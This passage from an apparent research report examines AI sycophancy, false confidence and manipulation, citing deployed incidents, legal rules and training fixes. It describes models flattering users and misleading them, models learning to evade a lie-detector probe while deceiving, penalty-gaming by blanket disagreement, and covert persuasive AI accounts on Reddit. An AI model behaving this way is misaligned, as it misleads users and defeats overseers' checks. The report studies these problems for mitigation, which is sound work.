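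Chandna and colleagues showed that Wen's training code had cut off some of the text the models needed, which is an important weakness in this comparison. A model that never saw the full problem has less information for recognising its own mistakes, so a probe might do better on a properly trained one. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues give some reason for optimism, because the models' own probabilities were a fairly good guide to their errors. Even so, this comparison shows that a probe's success on planted flaws is poor evidence that it will catch errors nobody planted.

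A probe can also detect a cue without detecting whether the cue influences the model. In Gemma 4, one of the models Kumar and Chopra tested, the internal pattern reliably indicated whether an endorsement was present, but changing the pattern did not reliably change whether the model followed the endorsement. A monitor based on that pattern would flag every cited source, including the good ones.

### What a score can predict about people

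A benchmark measures how often a model does something under test conditions. The number of people the model misleads also depends on how often such situations arise and how convincing the model is when they do. Suppose one version of a chatbot agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time and convinces 20% of those it agrees with, while a newer version agrees 10% of the time and convinces 60%. Both would mislead 6% of mistaken users, although the newer version would score much better on a sycophancy benchmark.

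Nothing suggests that the two usually cancel out so exactly, and a large fall in agreement with false beliefs is probably an improvement. Sycophancy scores have the most direct link to effects on people, because Cheng and colleagues found that agreement alone changes how justified people feel. The link is weaker for counts of manipulative tactics, which did not reliably predict persuasion in Google DeepMind's experiments with people. A benchmark that only counts tactics could therefore rank a less effective manipulator as more dangerous than a more effective one.

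Scores are most useful for comparing versions of one model on the same test, because many of the quirks of wording, simulator and judge stay constant. Using scores to predict which company's chatbot will mislead more people would require evidence that models with worse scores do mislead more people. None of the benchmarks described here has such evidence, and collecting it would be expensive. With ten models, the correlation between benchmark rank and users' false acceptance rate would have to be at least about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and each model would need its own group of participants.

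## Evidence from deployed systems and the rules that apply to them

Companies that run chatbots can see how their models behave in conversations with people who bring their own problems. No benchmark fully imitates these conversations, and the companies publish little of what they see. The best-known disclosure came from OpenAI, which withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it flattered and agreed with people too much.

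### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT ran on at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on 27 April by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot gets before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

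The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

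This explanation fits the training experiments in which models learned to manipulate simulated users for approval. But OpenAI did not report training a version without the new reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Neither account includes figures for how often the model was sycophantic or how many people acted on what it told them.

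OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company gave the users' positive response more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

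The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will also do well on a test that counts them. The testers' vague unease was better evidence because it didn't come from the same signal.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good;
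- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in how it uses feedback. That may help when bad advice has visible consequences, but a user who never finds out that an answer was wrong can stay satisfied with it for years.

### Real conversations with Claude

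*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic and two academic groups, is the largest public analysis of real conversations. It covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that Claude could leave someone with false beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or take over decisions that depend on their values. The first, which they call reality distortion, is closest to this report's subject.

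Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, "mild" includes sycophancy and failing to correct minor errors, while "severe" means confirming delusions or providing fabricated information.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief, such as telling Claude "you've opened my eyes". Sharma and colleagues point out that small rates still affect many people. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential.

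Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and under 1% of those about software development.

These rates are rough. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, because people often don't return to a chat to say that its advice went wrong. However, false alarms raise the measured rates, and wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of about 0.05%.

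The researchers also grouped about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential and examined summaries of each group. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, followed by false precision, which is unjustified detail about things nobody could know, such as what another person was secretly feeling. Outright fabrication was rare. In everyday use, agreement and false confidence may therefore mislead people more often than invented facts do. However, Claude wrote the summaries, and a model reading a transcript can recognise flattery more easily than a plausible false fact.

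### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower when users had acted against their own values, but this is almost true by definition, since the classifier often identified those cases from expressions of regret.

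One would expect this pattern if OpenAI was right about its thumbs signal, but it isn't proof. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker answer at the same point. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users.

A reward model can do better than raw user ratings, which suggest that users prefer disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. This did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

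### Milder sycophancy and the worst cases

Ordinary sycophancy is much more common than severe distortion. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In one common form, Claude agreed that the user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

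The sycophancy rate was 18% when the user had pushed back against Claude and 9% when they had not. Pressure probably does make Claude give in, as it did the models in the benchmark tests. But some of the difference may come from the grader's definition of sycophancy, which included failing to hold a position when challenged. That can happen only when the user pushes back.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. The study describes these cases in detail, but it can't show how common they are, because the participants were volunteers and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. It also didn't include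 heavy users who stayed well, so it can't show whether their chatbots were less sycophantic.

### The covert Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They used versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which were reportedly instructed not to prioritise ethics. For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies and an LLM judge chose one to publish. The researchers personalised some replies using the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the user's posting history.

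Reddit later let the forum's moderators release the AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used Llama 3.3 to label all 1,532 of them for eight kinds of biased reasoning.

| Label | What counted | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Availability heuristic | Treating a vivid case as evidence that something is common | 43.8% |
| Representativeness heuristic | Judging likelihood by fit with a stereotype or story | 40.5% |
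| Attribute substitution | Answering an easier question in place of a hard one | 40.4% |
| Illusion of validity | Stating an uncertain claim with unjustified certainty | 27.2% |
| Confirmation bias | Dismissing or suppressing evidence against one's own side | 24.4% |
| Law of small numbers | Drawing a general conclusion from a few cases | 20.4% |
| Affect heuristic | Using emotion in place of reasoning | 19.8% |
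| Base-rate neglect | Ignoring known statistics | 1.4% |

The paper's abstract lists confirmation bias among the most common biases, but it ranks fifth of the eight. The label here also refers to a fault in the comment's argument, not a bias in the reader, and the comments mostly argued against the reader's view.

Appeals to authority were even more common. About 75% of comments cited outside sources such as laws or research, 65% claimed personal experience, and 4% claimed formal credentials. The claims of personal experience are the clearest case of false authority in these records. A language model has never had a job or met a construction worker, so anyone who knew an AI wrote the comments would know these claims were false.

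The labels are only moderately well validated. Two people agreed with about 95% of the model's bias labels, but they checked the same 400 examples that had helped the researchers refine the definitions. Jaidka and Ahmed call the result an upper bound. For the authority labels, Jaidka and Ahmed relied on an earlier study's check of the same scheme. They report that human comments on the forum use authority much less, but that comparison comes from other studies rather than the same discussions.

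Some users gave awards to comments that they said had changed their minds, and publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 awards per account. However, the archive doesn't show which model or condition produced each comment, and the analysis didn't test whether comments with more of these features persuaded more people.

The experiment raised ethical problems because nobody on the forum had agreed to take part and the accounts impersonated professionals and people with traumatic pasts. The moderators found out only after the experiment had ended. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the lead researcher received a formal warning. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that studying the released comments involves no new intervention, and that ignoring the episode would not reduce the risk. Their defence is reasonable, although replies tailored to real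 people may still reveal what a model had inferred about them.

### Llama 4 and the public ranking

A company can also use style to make a whole model look better. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, which was not the version people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

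The operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It fell from second place to fifth when the ranking controlled for style. The standard version came 32nd.

Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only part of the gap between the two versions. The rest could come from a more cheerful tone, better content or luck. Scores were also close together, so a small difference in score could move a version many places in the ranking.

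Luck could matter because Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 versions that Meta had tested privately before the release. If 27 versions were equally good and random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. The researchers acknowledge that many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

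Meta's head of generative AI denied a different accusation, that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that "results were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. As with the other Arena results, none of this shows that the voters believed anything false.

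### What people would otherwise have believed

All these records show behaviour in real use, which laboratory studies can't do, but they don't show what a user would have believed without the AI. In the Claude conversations with reality distortion potential, users most often sought validation and then built on it. Someone who already suspected a conspiracy might have become just as convinced by reading a web forum, or might have dropped the idea if Claude had questioned it. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

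Companies could fill part of this gap, since their A/B tests already assign users at random. OpenAI had a comparison group for its GPT-4o update, but the company recorded whether people liked the model, not whether they formed more false beliefs.

### Laws on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct legal ban. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when all of the following hold:

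1. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
2. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

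The words "or effect" mean that a regulator doesn't have to prove that a company intended to distort anyone's behaviour. But the technique itself must still be subliminal, manipulative or deceptive, and clear writing is none of these in the ordinary sense. False confidence comes closer, because a lawyer could argue that a model deceives people if it sounds equally sure of everything, especially if the company's own tests had shown that users were accepting wrong answers as a result. Even then, the harm threshold would exclude most everyday errors, though perhaps not a wrong drug dose. The third condition also requires evidence of what would have happened otherwise, which conversation records can't provide.

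Legislators amended Article 5 in 2026, but for a different purpose. Since 2 December, it has also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. For the most capable models, it lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Unintended polish in a model's answers reaches a large population but isn't strategic, so it fits this description poorly.

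Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models by evaluating them, restricting their access to the market, and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By November, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

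Moore and colleagues note that 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter describes the behaviour more directly than Article 5 does, but it is not law.

### Developers' own policies

Developers have also set rules for themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management is still voluntary.

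Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Because it depends on how powerful a model is, a chatbot that makes millions of people slightly too sure of wrong answers could stay below it.

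The documents that describe how models should behave address the problem more directly. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to avoid sycophancy, to express uncertainty where it matters and not to steer users towards the model's own agenda. Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases, and asks Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has.

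Of the rules discussed here, only these clearly cover unintended false confidence, because they apply regardless of intent and require no proof of harm. But the standard in Anthropic's document is the model's own confidence, so a model that assigns a high probability to a wrong drug dose can state it firmly and still comply. To prevent this, training would also have to make the model's confidence match its accuracy.

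None of the rules restricts polish itself. A general ban would make little sense, since clear prose also helps people understand correct answers. The behaviour documents depend on the developer to enforce them. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, but no test in the release process checked whether the model complied.

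## Trials of training methods that reduce the effect

A policy against sycophancy or false confidence only helps if developers can train a model to follow it. Researchers have tried changing the reward, the training examples and the model's internal activity. They have tested most of these methods on benchmarks and only a few on people.

### Removing length from the reward

Raters favour long answers, so a model can raise its reward by padding its answers. Wen and colleagues cite a model that was trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer website Stack Exchange and learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

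Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a correction for answer length into the reward model in *ODIN*. Their reward model gives each answer two scores and is trained so that the sum predicts which answer raters preferred. Training also pushes one score to follow length and the other to be unrelated to it. The researchers then discarded the length score and trained the LLM on the other. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting LLM gave better answers.

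Correcting for length can go too far, because longer answers often contain more useful detail. Suppose raters add 0.4 to an answer's reward for every 100 extra words, regardless of content, and those words typically also contain detail worth 0.2. The reward then rises by 0.6 per 100 words. If the correction removes the full 0.6, the model no longer gains from padding, but it also gains nothing from adding the typical amount of useful detail.

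A developer also has to name and measure each cue before removing it. If the developer corrects only for length, a confident tone still raises the reward. Correcting for style also cannot help a reward model detect factual errors that its raters missed.

### Rewarding correct answers

Developers can leave raters out of the reward when an answer key or a program can check the answer. Wen and colleagues did this as a control in their experiment on misleading answers. On the reading questions, the model earned the reward only if it chose the right option. On the programming task, its solution had to pass all the benchmark's tests, not just the two simplest. People then judged the model's answers to a random 160 of the original 250 questions.

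The models became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, training had not rewarded the model for explaining its answers well, so its arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure", which did not count as approval. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

A company that chooses models by user approval in A/B tests would probably have picked the more misleading model, because the flawed programming reward raised approval much more with hardly any gain in correctness. The exact effects are uncertain, since the missing text that Chandna and colleagues found in the training code presumably affected this control as well.

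### Training a model to be checkable

A correct answer is of limited use if nobody can tell that it is correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to train for both in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A "prover" model writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a smaller "verifier" model judges them. Training repeats three steps:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using the known answers.
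2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that it accepts.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's next round of training.

The sneaky prover is meant to find the verifier's weaknesses. If the verifier accepts anything with neat equations, the sneaky prover will exploit this, and the next verifier will learn not to rely on them. To get its solutions accepted, the helpful prover then has to write steps that a weak checker can follow.

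People also checked solutions under time pressure. As the provers' training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. Training for correct answers alone could make solutions harder to follow.

The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness. The method also produces a model that is good at misleading people, which a developer would have to keep out of use. Training the verifier requires known answers. School mathematics is also unusually easy to check line by line, whereas a medical answer may depend on facts that a reader can't confirm from the reasoning, however clear it is.

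### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A reward for correctness alone gives a model no reason to admit doubt, since a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence *q* with each answer and trained them on

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts.

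Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model claims to be certain, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it says 60%, it averages 0.36. In general, if an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model gets its highest average score, *p*², by stating *p*. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model still scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

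Some other penalties for bad forecasts lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would earn about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, but it could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0%.

On benchmarks, this reward made stated confidence much more accurate without reducing the share of correct answers, including on types of questions not in the training data. Ordinary training on correctness made calibration worse.

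This could help users a good deal, because Steyvers and colleagues found that people believe an answer more when the model says it is sure. But the reward applies to a number, so a model could write three confident paragraphs with "confidence: 55%" underneath, and readers might respond to the paragraphs rather than to the number. A test with people would have to check that the wording of the whole answer expresses the doubt.

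### Feedback after the consequences

People often rate advice before they find out whether it was any good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed when people gave feedback in *RLHS*. They used the kind of simulated shop described earlier, in which a customer asks an AI assistant about products whose features are hidden.

Under ordinary RLHF, the rating depends on what the customer expects from a purchase, and the assistant can influence that expectation. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the model trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two of the three televisions had it. In hindsight training, the simulated customer makes a decision, and another language model, the "world model", simulates the outcome before the customer rates the assistant. If the assistant lied about the resolution, the customer has learned by then that the television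 lacks it.

Liang and colleagues also argue that the simulation need not be perfect. As long as the world model isn't given the conversation, the assistant's claims can't influence the simulated outcome, so exaggerating doesn't increase its reward. They are right about exaggeration, but the assistant could still learn the world model's mistakes. If the world model wrongly predicted that a useless supplement cures colds, training would reward the assistant for recommending it.

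Language models played the customers during training, but 200 people tested the assistants afterward in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. People rated the assistant once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. Buyers could then return the product, and returns were the measure of regret.

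| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

"True utility" is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1.

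This is the most direct evidence in this section that a change in training can protect people from bad advice. In the first row, people liked the two assistants about equally until they saw what they had bought, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

The study didn't include the model from before either kind of training, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from hindsight training helping and how much from immediate feedback doing harm. The shop also suits the method unusually well, because a product either has the feature or doesn't, and the customer finds out at once. Someone who follows bad pension advice may not find out for thirty years. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

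Many questions have no answer key and no outcome that anyone can simulate. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a method based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT devised for surveys that ask such questions. Respondents give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if 40% choose an answer and the predicted share was 25%, it scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. The idea is that people who know an unpopular truth also know that others will miss it, while those who are wrong expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

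The scoring rule assumes that respondents form their views independently. This assumption may not hold if the respondents are copies of one model, since they may all defer to the same user for the same reason.

### Training examples that make the user's opinion irrelevant

Correcting the reward may come too late to prevent sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every major training checkpoint of three open models. Sycophancy was typically well established by the end of training on ordinary text and example conversations, before training on preferences began. This fits the earlier finding that Claude 2 was somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning. These results suggest that developers should also look at the examples a model learns from, although ratings can still amplify an existing tendency.

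In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) generated training examples in which a user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer. A fictional user agrees or disagrees with a claim at random, and the model learns to give the correct verdict either way. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that this method needs correct labels.

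Their own method does not. It assumes that a model often answers properly until the user mentions an opinion, so the model can supply its own training examples:

1. The model answers a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?", with the options 5 and 4.
2. The researchers add a line in which the user prefers a wrong option.
3. They train the model to give its original answer to the altered question.

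A second version works on internal activity. It trains the model so that its activity while reading the altered question stays close to the original model's activity on the plain one. The quantity to minimise is the average of

‖*h*(altered) − *h*₀(plain)‖²

where *h* is a list of numbers describing the model's activity at one layer and one word or part of a word, and *h*₀ is the same list from the model before training. The average covers every layer, but only the text that both questions share at the end.

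Irpan and colleagues first checked whether it made sense for training to target internal activity. In a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, they overwrote the model's activity on the altered questions with its activity on the plain ones. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Overwriting a single layer raised it to only 65%. Training raised it to 64%, which was only part of the possible gain.

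They then tested both versions of the method on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using exam questions to which they had added a user's wrong suggestion. The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally well, and neither made the models noticeably worse at the original exam questions. Training on older answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo was worse in almost every case, probably because it also taught the models to answer like a weaker model. Another method, which also pushed the model away from its sycophantic answer, worked extremely well on the smallest model but did worst on Gemini.

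A model trained for consistency learns to stand by its first answer even when that answer is wrong. Someone also has to decide which parts of a prompt are irrelevant. A user's preference for option A should not change the answer to an exam question, but a mention of pregnancy is a good reason to change the answer to a question about a medicine. Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much, and their tests did not settle whether this happens.

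The method had a related side effect when the researchers applied it to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. Training on output cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, but Gemini also refused many more harmless requests that merely looked dangerous. Part of the increase in refusals came from how the researchers selected the final model, and they expect adding examples of harmless requests would reduce it.

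Changing the input may also reduce sycophancy without training. As its title indicates, *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) favours asking the model a question over telling it something. This takes far fewer resources than training, but a person or software has to rephrase the prompt each time.

### When a model becomes contrarian

According to *Yes boss the AI that always agrees with you is not helping*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they examined sided with a user's wrong answer more than 24% of the time. When the researchers penalised this, a model reportedly avoided the penalty by disagreeing with everything.

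The tests by Irpan and colleagues could not have detected a model that had learned to reject every suggestion from the user. The suggestions in their sycophancy test were always wrong, so such a model would have got a perfect score. Their test of general ability contained no suggestions, so it would have done well there too. Their training examples also contained only wrong suggestions. This doesn't show that their models became contrarian, but a fair test would include users who are right. Wei and colleagues' random opinions avoid the problem, because the user is sometimes right and the model can't do well by always disagreeing.

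*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to change its answer when a user gives it good reasons. In the pushback tests described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often corrected its arithmetic when a user objected. A method that simply made it change its answers less often would have prevented some of these corrections.

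### Steering a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, then push the model away from it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) call such directions *persona vectors*. They prompt a model to be sycophantic, prompt it again to be the opposite, and subtract the average internal activity in the second case from the average in the first. Steering then replaces the model's activity *h* at some layer with *h* − *αv*, where *v* is the resulting direction and *α* sets the strength of the push.

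The researchers tested steering on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using an LLM judge to score the replies. Steering reduced the unwanted traits, but strong steering during use also made the models worse at general knowledge questions.

In their other approach, they pushed the model towards sycophancy while training it on examples that would normally make it more sycophantic. Because the push already produced the sycophancy in the examples, training changed the model itself less. They removed the push after training, and the model was less sycophantic than if they had trained it without the push. This approach did less damage to general ability than their first one.

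Both approaches depend on the direction being labelled accurately. If it partly represents agreement in general, pushing against it will make the model less willing to agree with users who are right. A direction for sycophancy may also not cover other credibility cues, since Kumar and Chopra found that a model can resist users' wrong claims and still defer to "verified sources" that are wrong.

### Training against a detector

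*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, describes a method by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman for reducing behaviour that RLHF does not discourage enough. They trained a probe on labelled examples to detect sycophancy from the reward model's internal activity, then subtracted the probe's score from the reward. Optimising for the new reward made several open models less sycophantic.

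A model may learn to avoid detection rather than to be honest. If the probe responds mainly to compliments, a model can drop "great question!" and keep endorsing the user's mistake. Its sycophancy score would then fall, but its answers would be just as wrong and possibly more convincing, since open flattery makes some readers suspicious.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a similar risk in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They used a probe to flag deceptive answers for raters to inspect more closely, so the model was rewarded for deception only when the probe missed it. In some runs, the model learned to evade the probe and deceived in more than 85% of cases. It learned to be honest if the probe caught a large enough share of the lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

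Training against a detector can work, but it is risky when the detector is weak. For example, the probe that Wen and colleagues tried on their own model's errors was far too weak to train against. A developer should also keep a second, different detector out of training, because the first detector's score is no longer independent evidence once a model has learned to lower it.

### Warmth and accuracy

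Some developers make chatbots warmer, which can undo other work on accuracy. In the *Nature* paper *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to reply with more warmth and empathy, then tested them on factual questions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. In the 2025 preprint, the warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warm models were also more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

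The warm models did about as well as before on standard benchmarks, so a developer could easily miss the drop in accuracy. Versions trained to sound cold mostly kept their accuracy, which suggests that warmth caused the drop, rather than retraining in general.

Warmth seems to do harm mainly when a model learns to sacrifice accuracy for it. Cheng and colleagues kept the advice the same and found that a warm tone made little difference, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues retrained models and let the answers change. Models may learn this trade-off because people who are being kind often avoid contradicting someone who is upset. This is not a reason to make chatbots cold, since a cold answer that endorses a user's mistake is no safer than a warm one.

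Training could therefore aim for warm replies that still correct the user. For example, developers could generate warm versions of existing answers and keep only those that make the same factual claims as the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not readers, so it is unknown how many more people would have believed the warm models' errors.

### Lower scores and misled people

Of the methods described here, only hindsight feedback, prover-verifier games and the reward for correctness have been tested on whether people made better decisions or judged answers more accurately. Consistency training, probe penalties, persona vectors and calibration rewards have been tested with benchmarks or automated judges.

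Benchmark scores can miss a large benefit to people. On one sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better, Liang and colleagues' hindsight-trained model scored 0.667, slightly better than the 0.700 scored after training on immediate feedback. In the shop, the same change in training cut the regret rate from 64% to 23%. The two results don't conflict, because the benchmark covered different situations.

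Scores could also improve without much benefit. Dewey Labs' *Why does AI always agree with you* describes a Princeton experiment in which 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule with an AI's help. Of those whose AI gave unbiased examples, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary chatbot.

A chatbot can keep people from finding the rule in such a task without saying anything false. Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" and the user guesses "even numbers that go up by two". If the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12, the example fits both the rule and the wrong guess, so the user becomes more confident and learns nothing. The example 3, 7, 20 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess. None of the training methods above directly rewards a model for choosing such an example, and a benchmark that counts false agreement would not mark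 8, 10, 12 as an error.

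## Trials of help for users and raters

Help for people who read a model's answers has to improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, not just make them more suspicious. In the worked example, the plain-style readers accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If a warning lowered these rates to 60% and 20%, it would halve the false acceptance rate, but sensitivity (d′) would stay at 1.095, because the readers would be more reluctant to accept any answer but no better at telling right from wrong. If 90% of the answers were right, the share of correct verdicts would fall from 78% to 62%. A trial therefore has to include both good and bad advice to show that help improves judgment, and few of the trials with users include both.

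### Uncertainty, sources, prompts and warnings

Expressions of doubt can pass this test if they are accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found that people believe an answer less when the model says it is unsure. They also found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal probability of being right. A model that hedged every answer would fail the test, because it would lower belief in right and wrong answers equally.

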